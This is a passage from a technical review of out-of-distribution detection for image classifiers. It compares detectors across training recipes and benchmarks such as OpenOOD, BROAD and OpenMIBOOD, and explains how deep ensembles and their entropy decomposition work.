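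They also measured the features directly. From the original network to TorchVision 2, the average length of the feature vector fell to about a third and the total variance to about a quarter. The share of values close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. MixUp and CutMix shortened the feature vectors less. In the original network, ID images activate the units at a fairly constant level and OOD images activate them much more unevenly. ReAct relies on this difference, which faded across the three recipes, so capping high values no longer removed mainly what was unusual about OOD images. Distances and GRAM's statistics depend less on the size of the activations and held up better.

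AugMix fits this account. It alters images heavily but leaves their labels unchanged, and it gave the highest mean AUROC of all 56 classifiers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the recipes also differ in other ways, such as the length of training.

### The best type of detector also changes with the architecture

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) varied both the architecture and the training. It used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned on each ID dataset. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet. For VGG-13, the study compared three training methods: ordinary training with an added confidence estimator, a loss that lets the network use hints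 about the correct label, and a loss that lets it abstain. With five random seeds per combination of settings, this gave 280 VGG-13 networks and 40 transformers.

They compared 22 detection scores on six OOD datasets, which they sorted into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Their main measure was AUGRC, which averages the rate of undetected failures over all thresholds, rather than AUROC. Because small differences in AUGRC may be due to chance, they identified a group of top scores for each setting, with no statistically significant differences between them, instead of a single winner.

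On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were most often in the top group for near-OOD data. For mid- and far-OOD data, the leading scores were based on geometry. They included CTM, the largest cosine between the features and a class's weight vector, and fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. On the transformer, the top group for near-OOD data varied between ID datasets. For mid-OOD data, the top group for three of the four ID datasets included a score that measures how poorly a compressed description of the training features reproduces the input. Similar scores, such as ViM, were among the best on far-OOD data.

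Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these changes to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector points towards its mean. They measured the last property with

2 − 2 · cos(W, M)

where W contains all the weight vectors, M contains the class means measured from the overall mean, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two collections of numbers. Perfect alignment gives 0 and no alignment gives 2. The averages for VGG-13 ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 over the four ID datasets, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.93. For the transformer they ranged from 0.85 to 1.27, or cosines between about 0.37 and 0.57.

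This helps explain the results for CTM. If features cluster around their class mean and the weights point in the same direction, an ID image gets a cosine close to 1, while an OOD image that falls between classes gets a lower one. In the transformer, the weights point elsewhere, so a high cosine is weaker evidence that an image is ID. Feature length may explain why energy and the maximum logit did better on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. An OOD image with an unusually long feature vector can get a large logit even if it is poorly aligned with the class weights, whereas CTM divides out the length.

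Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call these explanations exploratory. The architectures also differ in pre-training, so the comparison cannot show whether architecture or pre-training changed the ranking. The evidence for a link between geometry and ranking is stronger. The 22 scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. For VGG-13, changing only the training method changed the geometry and the top group together, while changing only dropout, a common form of regularisation, did not.

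They then tried to choose detectors from the geometry alone. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 networks took eight measurements of a new ResNet-18 network and returned a shortlist, without using any OOD data for that network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM, the strongest single choice. This comparison strongly favors the shortlist, because it takes the best of about eight detectors. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the predictor's shortlists reduced the gap by about 36% on near- and mid-OOD data and 65% on far-OOD data. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet classifiers, the predictor did about as well as random shortlists, so it does not yet replace testing detectors on the classifier in question.

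The study also supports the finding about ReAct. On both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, adding ReAct to nine scores computed from the network's outputs made all nine worse on average. One weakness of the study is that its six OOD datasets include the flawed resized version of LSUN.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If accuracy improves detection, a method that also raises accuracy may look like a better detector than it is. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case for such a link. In the usual open-set tests, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC across three methods and the standard small datasets. Part of this correlation must come from differences in difficulty between the datasets, which range from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, since an easy dataset raises both numbers.

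On ImageNet, with unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the correlation across architectures was 0.88 for classes similar in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pre-training had included the supposedly unknown classes.

Vaze and colleagues then used the link to improve the baseline. They trained the ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, and replaced MSP with the maximum logit. This beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same training improvements, it also improved, but its advantage over the baseline became negligible. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline. Combining several networks further raised both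 accuracy and detection on TinyImageNet, so it is also unclear how much of a deep ensemble's gain in detection comes from being a better classifier.

Some of the link is simple arithmetic. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability a, the accuracy, so

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

where the two terms on the right compare OOD images with correctly and wrongly classified ID images. Across their 56 classifiers, Krumpl and colleagues report values of 90.7% and 67.7% for MSP, which often mistakes a misclassified ID image for an OOD one. With these values, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% lifts the AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%, even if the detector becomes no better at separating OOD images from either group. GRAM scores 89.7% on both, so it gains nothing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the effect by comparing OOD images only with correctly classified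 ID images.

Vaze and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Common losses, such as cross-entropy, are lowest when a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier with fewer errors should therefore come closer to this match, and its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. This reasoning depends on leaving the training targets unchanged, but MixUp and label smoothing change them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.6 points for the original ResNet-50 and 41.3 for the more accurate TorchVision 2 network.

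The 2026 results support a link between accuracy and detection only among classifiers no more accurate than the original ResNet-50, where Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Most of these classifiers had adversarial training, and the strength of that training may affect both accuracy and AUROC. Among more accurate classifiers the correlation was close to zero (−0.08), although detection was clearly worse with the ten newest training recipes. The decline was steep for SCALE and ReAct and negligible for GRAM. In a small test of four vision transformers, higher accuracy likewise did not bring better detection.

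These results can be reconciled with those of Vaze and colleagues, because accuracy varied for different reasons in the two studies. ResNets differ mainly in size, while Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and changed the training recipe. A larger network may improve both accuracy and detection, while strong regularisation improves accuracy but makes many detectors worse. The conflict over label smoothing is harder to settle. It was among the changes that improved results for Vaze and colleagues on small benchmarks, but it is also part of the TorchVision 2 recipe, under which the maximum logit did badly. Neither study isolates its effect on the same task.

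Accuracy also does not determine which detector is best. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for performance on ID data, the correlation between geometry and detector ranking was still between 0.32 and 0.59. For transformers, the correlation disappeared once they also controlled for the learning rate and the ID dataset.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Post-hoc detectors need to be compared on the same checkpoint, the same file of trained weights. The architecture and dataset are not enough to identify a checkpoint, as the two ResNet-50 networks above show, so a paper should name the exact checkpoint and its training recipe. It should also report the classifier's accuracy so that readers can notice when two papers used different networks under the same name.

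A method that changes the training needs more comparisons, because it produces a new classifier. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), for example, introduces a training loss that builds on Wei and colleagues' logit normalisation, and reports results for six detectors with and without this loss. All six, including MSP, ReAct and SCALE, improved on both near- and far-OOD data. If the paper had compared only SCALE on the new classifier with MSP on the old one, readers could not have told how much of the gain came from the loss. The ordinary classifier should also get the same training time and augmentation as the new one, since Vaze and colleagues showed how much a neglected baseline can gain from them.

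Testing on one checkpoint is enough to choose a detector for that checkpoint, but not to claim that the detector is better in general. Krumpl and colleagues recommend testing on classifiers trained with a wide range of recipes. For a standard network, they consider the top detectors on established benchmarks a reasonable choice. For a heavily regularised one, they advise either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM, or testing detectors on the network itself.

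Each training recipe also needs several random seeds, with every detector run on every resulting network. Computing the difference between two detectors on each network removes the variation that affects both equally. The spread of these differences then shows whether the better detector wins consistently or leads only because of one favourable run.

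## What have shared benchmarks fixed, and what do they leave out?

A shared benchmark gives every researcher the same images, base classifiers and tuning rules, so differences in score come mainly from the detectors. OpenOOD is the main one for image classifiers, and the three newer benchmarks described below all use its code.

In the first version, Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods from several fields on the same tests, so methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection could be compared directly. On four open-set tests, OpenMax, a method from open-set recognition, averaged an AUROC of 80.6%, lower than both the simple MSP baseline (83.9%) and the nearest-neighbour detector (85.5%).

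### How OpenOOD runs a comparison

Version 1.5 starts by fixing the datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose four ID datasets and gave each a near-OOD and a far-OOD group:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
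| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing power. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, so that a detector cannot rely on differences in style. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with known classes.

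The next step is to train the base classifiers. For each of the three smaller ID datasets, a ResNet-18 is trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in three independent runs. For ImageNet-1K, the post-hoc detectors use public networks that others have trained, so there is only one run.

For detectors with adjustable settings, OpenOOD then tries a list of settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, the validation images are 1,000 ID images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that the test leaves out. For ImageNet, the OOD validation images are 1,763 pictures held out from OpenImage-O. This prevents tuning on the test images, but TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images, so a detector can still be tuned to the general look of those collections. This is a milder form of the problem Cottier described for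 ODIN.

Methods such as outlier exposure get a fixed set of extra training images. To build the set for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597 that do not overlap with the OOD test classes. For ImageNet-1K, they found it too hard to collect extra images that avoid the test classes, so that comparison does not include outlier exposure.

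Finally, OpenOOD calculates the AUROC for each OOD dataset and averages it within the near and far groups, weighting each dataset equally regardless of size. For ImageNet, the known classes in SSB-hard would limit an otherwise perfect detector to about 79% on that dataset. Even with 100% on NINCO, the detector's near-OOD average would be about 90%, so near-OOD scores have less room to improve than they seem to.

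### No detector wins on every dataset

With the rules fixed, Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found no single winner. Six of them show how much the order changes between datasets:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
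| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| GRAM | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| Logit normalisation | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |

ASH had the highest far-OOD score of all post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, 10.5 points above MSP, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 12.2 points below MSP. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation over three CIFAR-10 runs was 2.6 points for ASH and 0.4 for MSP. The smaller network used for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, does not explain it either, because ASH beat MSP with the same architecture on ImageNet-200, by 93.9% to 90.1% on far-OOD data.

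Methods that change training also did better on small datasets than on large ones. Logit normalisation beat every post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it scored below MSP on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training on large datasets.

Near-OOD detection has improved far less than far-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, ASH scored only 2.2 points above MSP on near-OOD data. Combining ASH with AugMix training raised its score to 82.2%, the best near-OOD result of any combination tested. Progress has been slow probably partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far-OOD data.

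Zhang and colleagues also ran post-hoc detectors on two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The transformers were more accurate classifiers than the ResNet-50 (81.1% and 81.6%, against 76.2%), but detection was not clearly better with them. ASH and ReAct, the top two detectors on the ResNet-50, performed much worse on the transformers. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that also accounts for how typical an input is of the training data as a whole, performed much better on them than on the ResNet-50.

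Detectors also differ in running time and memory use, which papers rarely report. Zhang and colleagues timed them on batches of 200 ImageNet images. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the classifier's normal running time, while ASH and the nearest-neighbour detector were among those that could take orders of magnitude longer. The nearest-neighbour detector also has to store the features of training images.

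### The two versions reach different conclusions

Standardising a comparison means choosing its rules, and the choice can affect the result. The two versions of OpenOOD gave very different scores to some methods on CIFAR-10:

| AUROC (%), near / far | v1 | v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 / 89.6 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5 / 88.8 | 84.2 / 89.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 76.4 / 75.2 | 94.8 / 96.0 |

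Outlier exposure went from well below MSP to well above it. Several things had changed:

- The extra training images in v1 were the whole TinyImageNet training set, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is not purely OOD. Version 1.5 uses the 597 filtered classes.
- House numbers replaced FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the far-OOD group.
- Version 1.5 has stricter rules for validation data and also uses these data to choose which saved version of a network to test.
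- Version 1.5 averages three runs, while v1 reports one.
- The developers fixed errors in the code.

Zhang and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The new test images probably explain little of the near-OOD gain, since the near-OOD group stayed almost the same and MSP's result changed by only about a point. Chance is also unlikely to explain a gain of 18 points, because the standard deviation in v1.5 was 0.2. Class overlap between the extra images and the test should have helped outlier exposure in v1, so something else must have outweighed it. The v1 training may have gone badly, since the CIFAR-100 classifier with outlier exposure had an accuracy of 51.4%, against 77.1% for the ordinary one. In v1.5, the classifier with outlier exposure reached 76.8%.

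The change also affected the advice on whether to train with extra data. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that extra data seemed unnecessary, but in v1.5 outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score on both CIFAR datasets. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this result. Denipitiyage (2026) compares near-OOD results from OpenOOD with those of RankOOD, a new method that trains without outliers. Outlier exposure had the lowest average FPR95, 34.3% against 44.8% for RankOOD, but Denipitiyage considers outlier exposure less reliable because it favours outliers like those in its training data.

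The two versions also define near-OOD differently for ImageNet. The near-OOD group in v1 consisted of Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, dropped Species and ImageNet-O, and made SSB-hard and NINCO the new near-OOD group. On near-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 80.8% against 69.3% for MSP in v1, but 71.1% against 76.0% in v1.5. ImageNet-O probably accounts for part of the difference, because its images were selected for being ones that a ResNet-50 with MSP failed to flag as OOD, which puts MSP at a disadvantage.

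Separate studies can disagree in the same way. GRAM had the second-best average rank of 21 detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, but in OpenOOD v1.5 it ranked below MSP in both groups for all four ID datasets. Krumpl and colleagues used many more classifiers, retuned the detectors for each one, and added digit and artificial images to the test. Any of these differences, or differences in the code, could contribute to the disagreement.

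### Should a detector flag a blurry dog?

The standard OpenOOD test minimizes covariate shift by taking all its ID images from the same source as the training images. A second test, full-spectrum detection, adds images of known classes that look different from the training images. They come from ImageNet-C (15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise), ImageNet-R (the classes in other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a newer collection of photographs). All of these images count as ID, so a good detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog, for example. The OOD sets stay the same.

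Most detectors did much worse on this test. On ImageNet-1K, most near-OOD scores fell by more than 10 points. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD data. AUROC averages over all ID images, which explains the size of the drop. If half of them looked unusual and a detector could not tell these from OOD images at all, an AUROC of 76% would fall to 63%. MOS, which sorts the classes into larger groups during training, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

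Zhang and colleagues count these images as ID because a person would not call a blurry dog an unknown object, and because flagging it may withhold a correct classification. But the ResNet-50 classified only 54.4% of the mixed ID images correctly. Warnings about the rest could have been useful, even though the full-spectrum test counts them as mistakes.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, made the opposite choice. Their benchmark, BROAD, treats corrupted images as OOD. It uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and has 12 OOD datasets that cover five kinds of change:

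- new classes, from iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O;
- adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that aim to cause errors;
- synthetic images of known classes, from two image generators;
- four kinds of corruption, all at the highest strength;
- images that show several known classes at once.

The last group covers a problem that other benchmarks leave out. A classifier that must label every image either "dog" or "cat" has no right answer for a picture of both. Guille-Escuret and colleagues selected 2,000 photographs in which at least two known classes take up much of the picture. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They also built a control set of COCO images that each contain only one of the selected classes. All detectors were close to chance on the control set, so the results on the main set mostly reflect the number of classes in each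 image rather than the switch to another collection.

They tested existing post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. These are some of the results for the transformer:

| AUROC (%) | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 |
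| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |

The all-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector was the best existing method for attacks and corruptions. But it gave most images with several classes a higher confidence than ordinary ID images, so its AUROC on them was far below 50%. Every detector was weak on at least one kind of change. A high score on new classes, the only kind in the standard OpenOOD test, is therefore little evidence that a detector handles the other kinds well.

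BROAD rewards a detector for flagging corrupted images, while the full-spectrum test penalises it for doing so. The sensitivity that gave the Mahalanobis detector 95.6% in BROAD would therefore lower its score in a full-spectrum test. Both benchmarks are valid, but for different uses. The full-spectrum test suits a classifier that should keep working in bad weather, and BROAD suits a system in which a person should check any unusual image.

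### Rankings change again in medicine and biology

For medical images, even a small change in appearance can matter. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector should often notice when a hospital uses a different scanner, because a classifier trained on limited data may be unreliable on the new images. They therefore report covariate-shifted images separately from the ID data.

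OpenMIBOOD consists of three benchmarks with 14 datasets in total. The classifiers recognise dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Covariate shifts include a different scanner and smoke in the operating field. The near-OOD data include other types of cancer, unfamiliar instruments, and scans of brains with strokes or tumours. The far-OOD data include eye operations and heart scans.

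Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors. Their near-OOD averages differ greatly from the scores of Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-1K:

| Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 96.1 | 49.7 |
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| MSP | 53.2 | 76.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers was best on the medical images but at chance level on ImageNet-1K. Detectors that use features generally did better than those that use the classifier's outputs on medical images, but worse on ordinary photographs.

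The surgical videos show how detectors based on a classifier's outputs can fail. The classifier gave real graspers, a type of instrument it was trained to recognize, an average top probability of 79%. When it misclassified unfamiliar instruments from another dataset as graspers, the average was 94%. The output-based detectors had an average AUROC of only 33.7% on that dataset, which means they usually gave unfamiliar images higher confidence scores than familiar ones.

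The 96.1% average also needs some caution. The detector learns how to weight each layer from ID and OOD images. The OOD images came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test, though from separate splits. The detector also seems to react largely to differences between scanners. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. A hospital trying to detect a new disease on its usual scanner could not expect the average result.

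Biologists face a similar problem when they count plankton automatically, because underwater cameras also photograph bubbles, fragments and species the classifier does not know. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its test data from one collection of images taken in Daya Bay, China. Of the collection's 92 categories, 54 are ID, 26 less important kinds of plankton are near-OOD, and 12 kinds of bubbles, particles and other clutter are far-OOD. Because these images share a source, a detector cannot succeed on them just by recognising a different camera. A second far-OOD group contains ordinary computer-vision datasets such as CIFAR-10.

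Han and colleagues compared 22 post-hoc detectors, and ViM did best, especially on far-OOD data. They report FPR95 twice, once with ID as the positive class and once with OOD, which makes their figures easier to compare with other papers. But they trained nine network architectures and reported each detector's result on the architecture where it performed best. The scores therefore do not show how the detectors compare on the same classifier, and choosing the best of nine results makes each detector look better than it would on a network chosen in advance.

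### Other models and tasks

CLIP can classify images given a list of class names, without any training on ImageNet. For such a model, an image is OOD if its class is not on the list, even if the model can recognise that class.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD data, but results on near-OOD data were mixed. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, and this combination was better than the ordinary classifier in every detection test. They could use only MSP and the maximum logit in this comparison, because most detectors did not work with CLIP in this form.

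Researchers now develop detectors specifically for CLIP and still test them on OpenOOD's ImageNet datasets. Zhu (2026) reports that ANTS beat other training-free CLIP-based detectors on both near- and far-OOD data. The same images can be used to compare such detectors with each other, but a comparison with an ordinary classifier also reflects CLIP's much larger pre-training dataset.

Tasks other than classification have received much less attention. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues applied three detectors to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. The maximum logit got an AUROC of 59.6% on textures and 41.5% on scenes, while the energy score got 45.3% and 63.7%. Each of these two detectors did worse than chance on one of the datasets, even though neither dataset shows faces.

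### Deep ensembles are missing from the newer comparisons

Yang and colleagues included a deep ensemble in the first version of OpenOOD, where it was among the strongest methods. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, has none in its main results or list of methods. They gave priority to methods with public code from leading conferences and journals, which would not rule out deep ensembles. Their results include MDSEns, but this is the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of a single network, not a deep ensemble.

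The code for deep ensembles is still available in the OpenOOD repository. In June 2026, v1.5 was still the latest release, and Yang and colleagues listed deep ensembles among the repository's more than 60 methods. OpenOOD's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on the four standard and two full-spectrum tests, and researchers can submit new results.

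Adding an ensemble to the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 comparisons would require no new training. OpenOOD provides the networks from all three training runs, and averaging their predictions gives a three-member ensemble. But this would produce only one ensemble per dataset. Measuring how much the result varies across three separate ensembles of this size would take nine networks.

BROAD includes a method that its developers, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, call an ensemble, but it combines different detection scores from one network. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to up to eight scores for correctly classified ID images, and flagged inputs whose combination of scores was unlikely. Averaged over the five kinds of change, this raised the best AUROC from 77.6% to 84.4% on the transformer and from 71.9% to 73.9% on the ResNet-50. The most demanding version needed almost 14 times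 as much computation as running the ResNet-50 once. A deep ensemble with 14 members would need about the same amount, but they did not test one.

OpenMIBOOD has no deep ensemble either. Its closest method is dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and averages the predictions. Dropout's near-OOD average was 53.0%, almost the same as MSP's 53.2%. Han and colleagues trained each of their nine plankton architectures from three random starts, enough for several deep ensembles, but they compared only post-hoc detectors.

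## How does a deep ensemble detect unfamiliar inputs?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Researchers were already combining networks this way to raise accuracy when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the method to get more trustworthy probabilities. The main alternative at the time was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. These networks are often harder to implement and slower to train.

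### Train several networks and average them

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is 5.
2. Give each network its own random initial weights, and train it on the whole training set in its own random order.
3. For a new input, average the softmax probabilities of the M members: p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ, where pₘₖ is the probability that member m gives to class k.
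4. Compute a confidence from the average, such as its top probability or its entropy, and compare it with a threshold.

Each member trains independently with the ordinary classification loss, so the members can train in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also proposed adversarial training as an optional step. It helped on handwritten digits, but on house numbers its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

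Older ensembles, such as random forests, often train each member on a different random sample of the data. If N examples are drawn with replacement from a dataset of N, the sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network would learn from less data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. Different initial weights and a different order of training images were enough to produce different networks, because a neural network's loss has many separate minima.

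Averaging lowers the confidence when the members give the highest probability to different classes. Suppose that, with five classes, each of five members gives a probability of 0.96 to a different class and 0.01 to each of the others. The average is 0.2 for every class. If all five members instead give 0.96 to the same class, the average is still 0.96, and the ensemble is as overconfident as any one of them.

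Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles on classes absent from the training data. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other classes. In all three tests, adding members made the predictions for unknown classes less confident. Dropout, the single-network alternative, still made predictions with almost no entropy for some letters. The paper reports these results as histograms without AUROC values, so they show that uncertainty rises on unknown classes but not how well a threshold would separate unknown classes from known ones.

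The ensemble was also a better classifier. On ImageNet, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five networks.

### Two sources of entropy

The entropy of the averaged prediction can be high because each member is unsure or because the members contradict each other. These two contributions can be separated exactly. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is

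H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. For the ensemble's average p̄, replacing the first p̄ₖ in this formula with its definition gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ p̄ₖ

Since log₂ p̄ₖ = log₂ pₘₖ − log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ), the sum splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The left part is the average entropy of the members. The right part is the mutual information, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average. It equals the information we would gain about the predicted label by learning which member made the prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

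A case with two classes and two members shows the difference:

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so they also have the same total entropy and top probability. In the top row, both members make low-confidence predictions, while in the middle row, each predicts a different class with fairly high confidence.

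Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much data one collects. They interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) illustrates the distinction with deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy even if the training data contain many like it. The members should predict similar probabilities for it, so the mutual information should be low. By this reasoning, mutual information should be the better OOD score, because it stays low for inputs that are ambiguous but familiar.

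### Disagreement is a weak score on ImageNet

Deep ensembles are usually thought to detect OOD inputs because their members' predictions diverge away from the training data. Near the data, all members have to fit the same examples, so their predictions are similar. Farther away, the data constrain them less. The early results with letters seemed to support this. Members trained on digits agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits.

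Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers had mostly demonstrated this idea on simple, low-dimensional data. Xia and Bouganis tested it on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using five ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The nine OOD datasets ranged from ImageNet classes similar to the known ones to medical images and random noise. The table gives the averages over all nine datasets and the results for three of them. The single-network figures are averages over the five networks.

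| Score | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean FPR95 (%) | Similar ImageNet classes, AUROC | OpenImage-O, FPR95 | iNaturalist, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 84.5 | 66.6 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 60.8 |
| One network, entropy | 86.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 59.2 |
| One network, energy | 88.6 | 47.7 | 76.0 | 62.2 | 46.2 |
| Ensemble, MSP | 86.7 | 63.5 | 79.3 | 68.4 | 59.2 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 88.2 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
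| Ensemble, average member entropy | 88.1 | 57.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2 | 43.4 | 77.6 | 57.4 | 40.1 |

Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the five networks, had the lowest mean AUROC and the highest mean FPR95 in the comparison. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 31 percentage points higher than that of a single network scored by entropy, and the gap reached 40 points on some OOD datasets.

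The members still disagreed more on unfamiliar images, consistent with the usual explanation. On iNaturalist, their mutual information had an AUROC of 82.0%, well above chance, but single-network entropy reached 89.6% on the same images.

Xia and Bouganis explain the weakness of mutual information by looking at both parts of the entropy together. OOD images often make every member unsure, and unsure members cannot disagree strongly. If two members give (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they favour different classes, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.53 for the more confident pair in the table above. If an OOD image leaves both members at (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero, so by this measure the image would look completely familiar. A photograph of a known dog might get a much higher value if each member is confident of a different breed.

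They also found that, among images with the same average member entropy, mutual information was about the same for ID and OOD images, except on Textures, where it was slightly higher for OOD images. Mutual information also varied much less from image to image than average member entropy. Total entropy therefore closely follows average member entropy, and adding mutual information changes little.

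The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. A ResNet had confidently assigned all of its images to known classes, so the ensemble members are probably confident on them too, and they can disagree strongly by favoring different classes. Disagreement may therefore help on inputs where confidence scores fail, even if it performs poorly on average.

### Averaging several imperfect detectors

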